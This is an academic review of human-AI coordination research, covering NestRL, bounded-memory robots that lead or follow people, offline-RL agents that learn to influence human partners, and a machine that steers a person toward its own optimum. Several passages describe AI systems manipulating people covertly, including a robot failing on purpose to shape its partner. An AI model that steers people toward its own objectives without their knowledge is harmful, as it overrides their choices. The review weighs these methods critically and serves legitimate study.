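*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turned the cognitive hierarchy into a training method. It used a version of Overcooked with three salads. A divider separates the two cooks, and each salad needs two ingredients, one from each side, so neither cook can make one alone. The pair have 40 steps to deliver any one of the salads, and they play five episodes in a row without being able to talk.

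Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, each of which makes only its own salad. The level-1 agents train with all three programs, so they learn to work out which salad a partner is making. The level-2 agent then trains with ten level-1 agents whose networks no longer change. These level-1 agents can still respond to their partner, because every agent above level 0 bases its actions on a record of the interaction so far.

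Biswas and colleagues compared six agent designs, which differ mainly in how they represent the partner. PACE, for example, learns to identify which training partner it is playing with, while LIAM learns to predict what the partner sees and does. The five existing designs normally train with fixed partners, and with such partners they succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes. With adaptive partners that they had not met before, they managed only 35 to 56 per cent. All six designs did better after nested training:

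| Agent design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx (LIAM with memory of earlier episodes) | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

The lowest score with nested training is higher than the highest score without it, and LIAMx went from last place to first. The choice of training partners therefore mattered more than the design of the agent. Comparisons along a row are the safest, because each design faced its own set of ten test partners. When Biswas and colleagues compared results partner by partner, they reported significant gains for four designs, but not for PACE or LILI.

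The test partners came from the same process as NestRL's training partners, with different random starting points, so only the NestRL agents had practised with the kind of partner used in the test. A similar pattern appeared in a second game, where two players must stand beside the same piece of fruit and pick it up at the same time. NestRL's success fell from 94 per cent with fixed partners to 86 per cent with adaptive ones, while the other agents fell from at least 93 per cent to between 38 and 58 per cent. But the adaptive partners in this test also came from the same process as NestRL's training partners.

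### Who commits first

The agents' timing helps explain these scores. Biswas and colleagues count an agent as committed when it first picks up an ingredient of the salad that the pair end up making. Level-1 agents, which are trained only with fixed partners, committed second in 85.5 per cent of episodes with the fixed programs. Waiting makes sense when the partner will make the same salad regardless. But when two level-1 agents meet, each may wait for the other to choose, and time runs out.

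The level-2 agent trained with partners who wait and learned to go first, though Biswas and colleagues did not program this behaviour or reward it directly. It committed before its partner in about 80 per cent of episodes, typically by five steps. When it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84 per cent of the time. LIAM, LIAMx, LILI and Generalist, which trained with fixed partners, went first in only 23 to 46 per cent of episodes.

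The pair delivered a salad in 88.7 per cent of episodes when the level-2 agent led and 83.1 per cent when it followed, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .15). The comparison left out episodes in which no salad reached the plate, and in those both cooks may have waited too long, so the result may not count against the idea that leading helps.

A harder kitchen had six salads, but each partner could make only two, and the level-2 agent had to find out which. It would pick up an ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. Partners who could use the ingredient responded after a median of 12 steps, and those who could not took a median of 29. In 97.5 per cent of cases, the agent put its ingredient on the shared plate, a move it could not undo, only after the partner had handled something usable.

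This probing helped the agent more in avoiding a wrong first ingredient than in recovering from one. In 87 per cent of episodes the agent's first ingredient was one that the partner could use, well above the one in three expected by chance, probably because it remembered earlier episodes with the same partner. After a wrong first choice, it switched to a usable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those episodes succeeded. Without a switch, none did. NestRL succeeded in 77 per cent of all episodes in this kitchen, and the other designs in 28 to 41 per cent. The other designs had no nested training here, so the gap may come partly from NestRL's design.

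A language model with no training in the game could lead but was poor at probing. GPT-6.1, which acted in the kitchen through ready-made skills such as "chop" and "deliver", succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes when its adaptive partners could make every salad, compared with 82 per cent for NestRL. When partners could make only some of the salads, it succeeded in 33 per cent of episodes, though its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first episode with the same partner to 46 per cent in the fifth.

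*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) tested the same solution with a broader mix of partners. Its agent trains with some partners that know one convention and others that can adapt to several, but never to all. The agent must learn whether it can move its partner to a better convention or should accept the current one. When conventions differed in value, it generally scored 10 to 50 per cent more than rival methods with adaptive partners, and up to 5 per cent less with fixed ones.

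The loss with fixed partners comes from probing. In a 20-round matching game, the *ConventionPlay* agent spent three to six rounds testing a partner who would never change, while most rival agents gave in within three. In a manufacturing task, many of the rivals got stuck with adaptive partners because each side kept waiting for the other to commit. Sriraman and colleagues tested their agent only with programs, so their results don't show how people would react to being probed.

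### The test with 25 people

Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online, each of whom played ten 40-second episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, the best of the existing designs with adaptive partners. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). Deliveries rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly level with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = .008). Participants felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not significant (p = .071).

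The study gives reasonable evidence that NestRL was the better partner, but with 25 people, the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The observed difference was 27.6 percentage points, and the reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 51 points.

Having PACE as the only comparison also makes the cause harder to identify. NestRL and PACE share most of their architecture, but PACE trained with fixed partners and had extra rewards for identifying its partner. An agent with NestRL's design, trained with fixed partners, would have been a better control. That agent had scored 63 per cent with adaptive programs, compared with 56 for PACE. A version of PACE with nested training would have shown whether the method helps people regardless of the agent's design, as it helped the programs.

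The method also assumes that people adapt roughly as level-1 agents do, by waiting to see what the partner wants and then going along with it. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes irrational and may not adapt by reasoning about their partner, and did not model anyone above level 2. Nested training with level-1 partners does not prepare the agent for a person who starts to lead after learning that the AI usually waits, or for one who resists after learning that it usually leads.

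NestRL scored 82 per cent with adaptive programs and 79.6 with people, and PACE scored 56 and 52. These close results may not support the assumption, because every participant had first practised for eleven episodes with rule-based partners, and the instructions warned that a partner might prefer a particular salad. The level-1 agents had learned to wait and follow by training with much the same kind of partner. If some participants also learned this from the practice rounds, the study shows how well NestRL works with people who have been taught to follow. A group that started without this practice would show how many people follow without being taught.

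## Should the AI follow or lead a partner who learns?

NestRL's agent learned to choose a salad first because its training partners waited for someone else to choose. An AI may also have a reason to lead a partner who has already settled on a convention, if another one would be better for both. In the earlier game, a person and an AI get 10 each if both play A, 6 each if both play B, and nothing if they play differently. In a single round with a person who plays B, the AI's best choice is to play B too. Over many rounds, the AI can play A and get nothing for a few rounds so that she comes to expect A.

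### The price of a better convention

Suppose the person uses fictitious play, counting the AI's past moves to predict the next one. She starts as if she had already seen 3 rounds of A and 7 of B, so she puts the probability of A at 0.3, and she will play A once it is above 0.375. If the AI plays A in every round, the game goes like this:

| Round | Her probability that the AI plays A | Her move | AI's total if it leads | AI's total if it follows |
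|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | B | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | B | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | A | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.46 | A | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.50 | A | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | A | 40 | 36 |

Two rounds with a payoff of zero are enough to get the person to switch to A, and from the sixth round on, leading has a higher total payoff than following. After 20 rounds, leading has earned 180 and following 120. The person receives the same payoffs as the AI, so she gains equally from its leading.

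The AI may not know whether its partner learns in this way. A stubborn partner might play B whatever the AI did. Both kinds of partner play B in the first two rounds, so the AI has to play A a third time to tell which it has. If the partner plays B again, the AI can switch to B for the remaining 17 rounds and finish with 102, which is 18 less than it would have earned by following. With an adaptable partner it gains 60. If *p* is the probability that the partner is adaptable, leading has the higher expected payoff when 60*p* > 18(1 − *p*), or *p* > 3/13, about 23 per cent. If the AI could see the partner's third move before making its own, it would lose only two rounds to a stubborn partner, and the threshold would fall to 1/6.

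The threshold also depends on the length of the game, falling from 47 per cent for 10 rounds to below 5 per cent for 100. Sriraman and colleagues' *ConventionPlay* agent faced the same trade-off, gaining a lot with adaptive partners and losing a little with fixed ones.

The person's past experience matters as much as her current belief. If her 0.3 came from 30 rounds of A and 70 of B, the AI would have to play A 13 times before A looked strictly better to her, and leading would not overtake following until round 33. Following also adds to her experience of B, so if the AI plays B for the first ten rounds and only then tries A, she needs eight rounds to switch to A instead of two. An AI that waits to learn more about its partner before leading may therefore make her harder to lead.

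### Estimating whether a person will switch

A person who counts moves gets closer to switching each time the AI plays A. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) instead use a *bounded-memory adaptation model*, in which a person pursues one goal at a time and infers the robot's goal from its last few moves. If the goals differ, she switches to the robot's goal at the next step with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. They call α her *adaptability* and assume that it stays the same throughout the task.

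The robot doesn't know α, so it estimates the value while acting. It first treats the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely. Whenever the person sees the robot pursuing another goal and keeps to her own, the robot uses Bayes' rule to give the low values more weight. If the robot's goal is obvious to her, its estimate of the chance that she will switch at the next step starts at 50 per cent and falls to 25 per cent after one refusal, 17 per cent after two and 12 per cent after three.

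The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting both progress on the task and what it may learn about α. In the experiments, it started towards the goal it rated higher. It continued if the person switched to that goal, and it gave way once it was confident that she wouldn't. The same strategy can therefore produce leading or following, depending on how the person responds.

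A refusal leads to opposite conclusions under the two models. In the game above, the person who counts moves is certain to play A after two refusals, but a robot using the bounded-memory model would give her only a 17 per cent chance of doing so and might give up one round too early. A robot that assumed everyone was counting would persist too long with somebody who never meant to switch.

How much the robot assumes a person remembers also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot's model assumed that they responded only to its previous move. In 23 per cent of the sessions, person and robot kept switching to each other's goal at the same time, like two people dodging in a corridor. When a person went back to her original goal, the robot had just been pursuing that goal, so its model counted her return as adapting to the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues fixed this by assuming that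 people remember three moves.

### The experiment with two bottles

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested the idea with a robot arm that people operated with a joystick. The joystick only sent requests, and the arm's program controlled its movement. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal could therefore have ignored the person. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the robot up to 0.32 points for every step in which it appeared to pursue a different goal from the person's.

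Fifty-one people each cleared two bottles from a table three times, with one of three robots. One robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped them reach it. Another estimated how adaptable the person was and led or followed accordingly. The third always went for the bottle its program rated higher.

With the robot that estimated adaptability, 9 of 16 people were steering towards its preferred bottle by the last trial. Three others had done so in an earlier trial but then returned to their first choice. With the robot that followed, 15 of 17 people kept to their first choice in all three trials. All but one of the people who switched to the robot's preferred bottle gave reasons connected with what the robot did, so the robot probably caused most of the switching.

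People trusted the robot that estimated adaptability more than the one that never yielded (p = .010), and they thought they had collaborated better with it (p = .017). Trust was highest with the robot that followed, but not significantly higher than with the one that estimated adaptability. With groups of 16 and 17, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, so leading may still reduce trust.

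Nikolaidis and colleagues also report that the robot that estimated adaptability performed better than the one that followed (p = .001), but this result depends on how they defined performance. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions. The experimenters asked each person which bottle she wanted first, then made the other one the "optimal" goal, worth 11 points against 10. They meant this to represent a case where, for instance, one bottle was heavier and should go into the bin first, but nothing in the experiment made either bottle better.

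The performance score therefore measures only how often the arm went to the bottle the person had not chosen. The robot that never yielded was certain to score highest, and the robot that followed could do well only if people changed their minds unprompted. The possible gain was also small. If the arm went to the higher-rated bottle for nine people in the last trial and to the other for seven, the average was about 10.6, compared with 10 for pure following.

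The experiment shows that many people will give up a preference they have little reason to hold. The researchers had also told people in the first two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made them more willing to go along with it. Someone who wanted the left bottle because it held her medicine might be much harder to persuade, and the robot would be wrong to try.

In simulations, even users who never adapted didn't always get the bottle they wanted. Some began by pushing the joystick straight ahead, which didn't indicate their preference. By the time the robot had inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to the bottle it rated higher and continued to it.

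### Carrying a table

The table-carrying study came closer to a real conflict between two ways of doing a job. A person and a robot called HERB had to turn a table to carry it through a door. HERB's camera pointed forward, so the researchers assumed that the team would do better if HERB faced the door. Inexperienced people would not know this. If the two tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it did not move, so HERB could finish with a stubborn partner only by giving way.

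People took part in the study online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. Nikolaidis and colleagues encouraged them to prefer the worse direction by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way. They excluded anyone who preferred HERB's direction from the start, which left 69 people. Some worked with a robot that had learned their preference through *cross-training*, in which the person and robot swap roles so that the person can show what she wants. Others worked with the robot that estimated adaptability, or with one that never yielded.

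By the end, 57 per cent of people had switched to HERB's direction when it estimated their adaptability, compared with 26 per cent after cross-training (p = .036). So a fair number of people switch even when the robot doesn't plan to lead them, although the cross-trained robot also began by turning the table its own way.

The evidence on trust is better here than in the bottle experiment, because the researchers tested directly whether the leading robot scored more than half a point worse on a five-point scale. They could rule this out for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration. People also found the leading robot more trustworthy than one that never yielded (p = .048). One in five of the people who worked with the unyielding robot made negative comments about it, and some blamed its engineers.

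In a further study, 43 people did the table task twice, with HERB starting from scratch the second time. Those who trusted HERB more at the start, and those who were less confident in their own ability, were more likely to switch to its direction. Whether people follow may therefore depend more on how much they doubt themselves than on who is right, so a hesitant person could give up a good plan.

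Everyone who had changed direction the first time kept to HERB's direction the second time. This bears on the repeated-game argument, in which the AI accepts a loss once to change the convention and benefits from then on. But only 13 per cent of those who had kept their own direction the first time changed it the second time. They trusted HERB more after it had adapted to them, and the researchers had hoped this trust would make them more willing to follow it. But they had also become more confident that their own way worked.

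### Learning that the robot will give in

Yielding to a person on one task can affect the next. In another online study, 58 people did the table task and then met HERB in a hallway, where the person and the robot had to take different sides. The researchers asked people which side they preferred and made HERB prefer the same one. In the hallway, 79 per cent of those who had held out over the table held out again, while only half of those who had changed direction over the table gave way.

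Many of the holdouts had seen HERB disagree at first and then give in, and they expected it to do so again. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one wrote. Others relied on a convention from outside the experiment. Among those who had adapted over the table but held out in the hallway, 29 per cent said they were on the correct side, because people should walk on the right.

This is a problem for a model that treats α as a fixed property of a person. The same person can be adaptable about a table but stubborn about a hallway, and what she does may depend on what the robot did last time. In the repeated game, giving up after three failed rounds lowered the score by 18 points and had no further effect. If the person also learns from this that holding out works, the total loss is larger, and a robot that expects to meet her again should be slower to start a contest it will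 probably lose.

The study doesn't establish how large this effect is. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in behaviour in the second, and some people may be more stubborn than others. Randomly assigning people to a table-carrying robot that yielded early, late or never would help separate their character from what they learned from the robot.

### Teaching by example among people

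People who stand their ground so that a robot will learn to yield are doing what economists call *strategic teaching*. They choose an action partly for its immediate payoff and partly for its effect on what others will do later. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, compared an account in which players only learn from experience with one in which some players also realise that others are learning and try to influence what they learn. The second account was better at describing and predicting how people played.

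In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho apply the idea to games in which one long-run player meets a group of short-run players who don't know its type. Some long-run players think only about the current round, while sophisticated ones anticipate how the short-run players will adjust and teach them whatever serves the teacher's long-run payoff.

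This is indirect evidence, since a model can fit people's choices without describing their reasoning. The teachers in these models also act in their own interest, so their success doesn't imply that the people they teach will benefit. A common-payoff game removes that worry, but both partners may still try to teach at once. If the person and the AI disagree about which convention is better, and each keeps to its own choice in the hope that the other will learn, they will get nothing until one of them gives up. The bounded-memory model doesn't represent a person who is trying to teach, so the robot will treat her deliberate refusals as low adaptability and give in, as she intended.

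### Learning to influence people from recordings

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robots could lead only by pursuing a goal and waiting for the person to join them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let agents discover other ways of leading. The agents learned from recordings of people playing Overcooked with one another, without practising with people or in a simulator. This method, *offline reinforcement learning*, uses the recordings to estimate how much reward each action is likely to lead to in each situation.

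The agents could learn to influence people even though the recordings contained no example of the influence they needed. In one recording, for instance, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player sees a plate nearby, stops what she was doing and uses it to serve a soup. Offline training can combine the two because the first ends in a situation similar to the one in which the second begins. The agent learns that leaving a plate near its partner can lead the partner to serve the soup.

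One test used the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, with double reward for any soup the human partner delivered. The agent put a plate beside its partner and went to fetch ingredients. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the person then dropped her onion and served the soup. Another test gave double reward for soups made only of tomatoes. Ten people took part, and the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of agent and kitchen. The offline agent scored higher on average than both the agents that imitated the recorded players and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

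A second version of the agent also estimated what its partner was currently trying to do, so that it could stop trying to influence her once it had succeeded. If the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent stood in her way. Once she turned to the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. It scored clearly higher than an agent that responded only to the current situation, and higher than one that received the same history of play but wasn't trained to summarise the partner's strategy.

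To check that the agents succeeded by changing people's behaviour, Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a program that always picked up onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the best agent's lead did not come from being better at cooking. Most of the Overcooked studies lack this kind of control.

Their other evidence is weaker. They infer that people had changed because pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. But the pots start empty, and a pair can't earn anything until it has cooked and delivered its first soup, so even a pair that never learned anything would probably earn more at the end. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the study had only ten people, each of whom played with every agent.

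The design assumed that people would keep playing for the ordinary score, without knowing that tomato soup or their own deliveries earned extra. If so, the agent spent its time working around missing information that people could have been given in one sentence. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds speech to the bounded-memory model, so that a robot can talk to its partner as well as act.

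### Following the robot or learning from it

Whether the AI should lead depends partly on who knows more about the payoffs. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, recommend following when the person's preference defines a good result. In many assembly jobs, for example, the required precision and completion time are set in advance, but the mechanic chooses the order of the steps. If he likes to work from left to right, a robot that persuades him to work from right to left does not improve the result.

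Following is also enough when the person knows where things have to go. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) presents a humanoid robot that helps people carry boxes, carts and stretchers. The robot works out the direction they want from the force of their pushes, then keeps moving that way by itself. Tests measured how much force people needed to move it, and 23 people rated how well it complied.

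A robot may have information that its partner lacks, such as images from its own camera. In that case, Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend that the robot lead, and they give it a reward that differs from the partner's. The two still share a goal in the ordinary sense if the partner would agree with the robot's ranking of the goals once she had the same information. If she would still disagree, their interests conflict. The robot's designers have to decide which case applies, because the planning method assumes that the robot's ranking is correct.

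Hong and colleagues raise the same concern about their own agents. An agent that knows more than a person can coach her, but one with the wrong objective or a mistaken view of the situation will make her do worse. They call for agents that account for their own uncertainty. In the repeated game, an AI that was unsure whether A really yielded 10 would need a higher chance of an adaptable partner, or a longer game, for leading to be worthwhile.

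People can also adopt the robot's approach for different reasons. In the bounded-memory model, α is the same whether the robot is right or wrong, so a mistaken robot can lead an adaptable person just as easily as a correct one. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) instead models a person who learns what the robot can and can't do. In its table-clearing task, the robot doesn't know where a green bin is. If it reaches for the nearest bottle while the green bin is in the way, it may push that bin and knock a second bin off the table, along with any cups inside. A person who sees this has good reason to move the bins next time.

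Under that model, failing on purpose early in the task can be worthwhile for the robot, because its partner learns to prevent worse failures later. This way of leading has a safeguard, since a person who has seen the bin fall can use that evidence to judge for herself whether moving it is worth the trouble. The safeguard is missing when she changes direction because the robot keeps pulling, since she has then learned only what the robot will do.

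## Who gains when the AI and the person want different things?

In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, an AI that leads its partner to the better convention raises both payoffs. In a general-sum game, leading may help only the leader. The two people who want to dine together, for example, prefer different restaurants. If the first diner says she has already paid for a table at her favourite, the second will join her, because he gets 1 for eating with her there and nothing for eating apart. She gets 2.

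This is a *Stackelberg outcome*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such situations in 1934. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, learns of it and makes a best response.

### What a commitment is worth

Suppose that a robot and a person share a workshop trolley. Each evening the robot can return the trolley or keep it, and the person plans the next day's work before she finds out which. She gets 1 if her plan turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. The robot saves 1 by keeping the trolley, but it gains 2 if she plans to use it, because she then does the heavy jobs. The robot's payoff comes first:

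| | Person plans to use the trolley | Person plans to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot returns it** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Robot keeps it** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without a commitment, the robot does better by keeping the trolley, whatever the person plans. She can work this out, so she plans to do without it, and the robot gets 2 while she gets 1. If the robot can commit to returning the trolley, she plans to use it, and the robot gets 3 while she still gets 1.

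The robot can do even better by committing to return the trolley on a random 51 per cent of evenings. Planning to use it is still her best response, since she will be right slightly more often than not. The robot now averages 3.49 and she averages 0.51, about half of what she got when nobody could commit. Being able to commit therefore helps the leader in this game, but whether it helps the follower depends on which commitment the leader chooses.

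In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to any strategy, including a random one, does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in an equilibrium. Their proof also covers the harder case where the follower has several equally good responses and may pick one that is bad for the leader.

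The result compares leading only with moving at the same time, and following may sometimes be better than either. In a simple economic model, von Stengel found that the players may both want to go first or both want to go second. The result also assumes that the leader can commit to anything. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that some restrictions on a leader's choice of commitments can leave the leader worse off than in any equilibrium without commitment.

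A commitment also has to be binding, and the follower has to know about it. Once the person has planned to use the trolley, the robot would gain by breaking its promise and keeping the trolley. Designers can make a robot's promise binding by writing it into the program, but the promise won't change the person's plans unless she learns of it, from an announcement or from experience.

### Why a fast follower gives up the lead

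An AI can also make a person the leader without either of them intending it. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, showed this in an online game about keeping a bar on a screen as short as possible. The person moved a cursor left or right, which set a number *h* between −1 and 1. The machine chose a number *m*, which she could not see. The height of the bar depended on both numbers through her *cost*, which works like a payoff except that lower is better:

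person's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*²

Each player's best response is the number at which no small change lowers its cost. For the machine, this means *m* − *h* = 0, so it copies the person and sets *m* = *h*. For the person, it means *h* − *m*/3 + 2/15 = 0, so *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at the Nash equilibrium, *h* = *m* = −0.2.

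Now suppose the person leads. Since the machine will copy her, she can replace *m* with *h* in her own cost, which becomes (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125. This is lowest at *h* = 0.2, so the person-led Stackelberg outcome is 0.2 for both. Chasnov and colleagues chose the costs to keep this outcome well apart from the Nash equilibrium and from two others that matter below. Putting the numbers into the formulas gives each player's cost:

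| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person-led Stackelberg outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent mutual conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine updated its number 60 times a second by moving a fraction α of the way towards *h*. Twenty people each played 14 rounds of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α, in random order. The machine stayed at −0.2 when α was 0 and copied the person at every update when α was 1.

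The machine's speed matters because it affects the cost the person sees when she tries a new position. Suppose both players are at −0.2, where her cost is 0.144, and she moves the cursor to 0. If the machine hasn't yet moved, her cost rises to 0.164, and she will probably go back. If it has already followed her to 0, her cost falls to 0.096, and she has a reason to keep going. With the fast machine, the bar always includes its response, so she can find the best position for a leader by watching the bar, without knowing that she is leading or even that another player exists.

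People behaved as this predicts. Their positions averaged close to −0.2 at the slowest setting and close to 0.2 at the fastest, and neither average differed significantly from the prediction (p = .20 and p = .49). The slow result shows only that people find their best response to a machine that stays still, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its own part of the Nash equilibrium. If they had fixed it at −0.08 instead, the person's best response would have been −0.16, and the machine's cost would have fallen from 0.020 to 0.016, the lowest it can reach by committing to a single number.

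Other work suggests that the effect of speed isn't limited to this small game. Isa (2024) simulated a game in which one player controlled 64 numbers and the other 128, and again found that slow adaptation led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast adaptation towards the Stackelberg outcome. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* reports a 2024 experiment that compared two displays, one showing only the current cost and the other a heat map of nearby costs, and found that the display can also change the outcome.

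When two people play, neither usually has such an advantage in speed. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. The pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria, but when one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution.

### A better model that made the machine worse off

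In their second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine learn how the person responded to it. The machine now followed a rule, *m* = *Lh*, and began by copying her (*L* = 1). In the second round of each pair, it added a small constant to its number, then compared the two rounds to estimate how far *h* moved for each unit that *m* moved. It then changed *L* to the best value given that estimate. It repeated this ten times with each of 20 new people.

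In theory, the first estimate is −0.2, which means that if the machine moves further right, the person moves slightly left. Her move left would lower the machine's cost, which falls as *h* gets closer to zero, so the machine raises *L* to about 1.17. But her own cost is lowest when *m* is 0.7, and with the higher *L*, each step she takes to the right brings the machine further towards 0.7, so she moves right instead. Her position shifts from 0.2 to about 0.24, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.031.

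The process settles when each player's estimate of the other's rule is correct and each rule is the best one given that estimate. Game theorists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. Here, *L* is about 1.35 and the person moves about −0.54 for each unit the machine moves. Her cost is lower than when she led, and the machine's cost has more than doubled.

The rules people and machines used at the end did not differ significantly from these predictions. Their positions moved in the predicted direction, but not as far as predicted (p = .02). Based on the reported statistics, the average *h* was about 0.25, compared with a predicted 0.276.

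The machine's model of the person was accurate each time it was measured, but acting on it still made the machine worse off. The model described how she responded to the machine's current rule and left out how her response would change when the rule changed. Retraining an AI on behaviour that its previous version caused is the same mistake.

### Steering the person to the machine's optimum

In the third experiment, the machine had no model of the human. It still used the rule *m* = *Lh*, but it played one round with its current *L* and another with a slightly different *L*, then compared its cost in the two. It then changed *L* in the direction that lowered the cost. Each round lasted 20 seconds, which gave people time to adjust, so the comparison included their response.

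For example, when *L* is 1, the person's best position is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. When *L* is 0.9, her best position is about 0.17 and the machine's cost is about 0.014, so the machine lowers *L*. It keeps doing so until *L* reaches 5/11. At that value, moving slightly right from zero directly raises her cost by 2/15 per unit, but the machine's response lowers it by 5/11 × 22/75, which is also 2/15. She therefore has no reason to leave zero, where the machine's cost is lowest.

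This is a *reverse Stackelberg outcome*, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower instead of to an action. The machine could lower its cost only to 0.016 by committing to a single number, but it lowers its cost to 0 by committing to a rule.

The experiment came close to this outcome. After nine adjustments, the average *h* was about 0.04, going by the reported statistics, and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum (p = .07), but its final rule still differed from the predicted one (p = .01). However, the sample size is unclear. Dividing a test statistic of this kind by its effect size gives roughly the square root of the number of people. This gives about 20 people for the second experiment, as reported, but only about ten for the third, although the 2023 paper reports 20 for that one too. With 20 people and effects of the same size, the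 remaining distance from the machine's optimum would have been significant.

Still, there is good evidence that the method steers people. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting rule, with nine different targets for the machine, and with cost functions of another mathematical form, and people moved towards the machine's optimum each time. A version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

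The paper describes the third result as helping the machine and hurting the person. That is true relative to the start of the experiment, since her cost rose from 0.080, when she led, to 0.096. But 0.096 is still well below the 0.144 she would have had at the Nash equilibrium. The machine that steered her left both of them better off than one that stayed at −0.2.

The people in these experiments also had little reason to resist. The researchers assigned their costs, and everyone received $2 however tall the bar was. The bar showed the square root of the cost, so at the machine's optimum it was only about 10 per cent taller than when the person led. Since the person never saw *m*, she could hardly tell that another player was gaining from her choices. Someone who lost money and could see who was taking it might refuse, even if refusing lost her more money.

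Steering can also benefit the person being steered. Chasnov and colleagues suggest using such methods in devices such as exoskeletons, where designers could have the machine minimize the energy the wearer uses. The machine's optimum would then be good for the wearer, and the device could find it without first working out her preferences.

### When people steer the machine

People can also exploit a machine that adapts to them. *Rage against the machines* (Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, 2010) describes a large internet experiment in which people competed with computer programs in a duopoly, a market with two firms. Each program followed one of five learning rules: best response, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The players did not know which rule their opponent used.

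A player can exploit a best-responding rival. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 12 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. A firm's best response is then half of 12 minus the other's output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose a person produces 6 in every round. A program that best-responds to her last choice produces 3, so she earns 18 and the program earns 9.

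To keep this up, she has to ignore her best response. When the program produces 3, she could earn 20.25 by cutting her output to 4.5, but the program would then produce more in the next round, and she would begin to lose her advantage. Accepting less now to influence the program later is called strategic teaching, which Camerer and colleagues studied among people. Duersch and colleagues found that people did this often and could exploit every learning rule except imitation.

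Imitation probably resists exploitation because it makes greed unprofitable. Suppose a program copies whichever firm earned more in the last round. If the human player produces 6 and earns 18, the program produces 6 in the next round too. Their combined output is then 12, and both earn nothing. The program doesn't need to predict her choices to do this. By contrast, a program that correctly predicts her output and makes its best response reacts exactly as she needs it to in order to exploit it.

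People probably differ in how well they can influence an AI that adapts to them. *Belief over reward in human and AI competition* measured how much participants formed beliefs about their opponents' beliefs. Participants who did this more performed better, particularly in roles with more influence over the opponent. Such people may be able to lead an adaptive AI, while others end up following it.

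### Stubbornness and threats

Designers who don't want their AI exploited can make it lead instead. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tests two ways of doing this, with a simple Q-learning program as the follower. The program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

One leader, Bully, always takes the action that would give it the highest payoff if the other player made a best response. The other, Godfather, looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves. It plays its part of the pair if the other player played the other part in the last round. Otherwise, it takes the action that most limits the other player's payoff.

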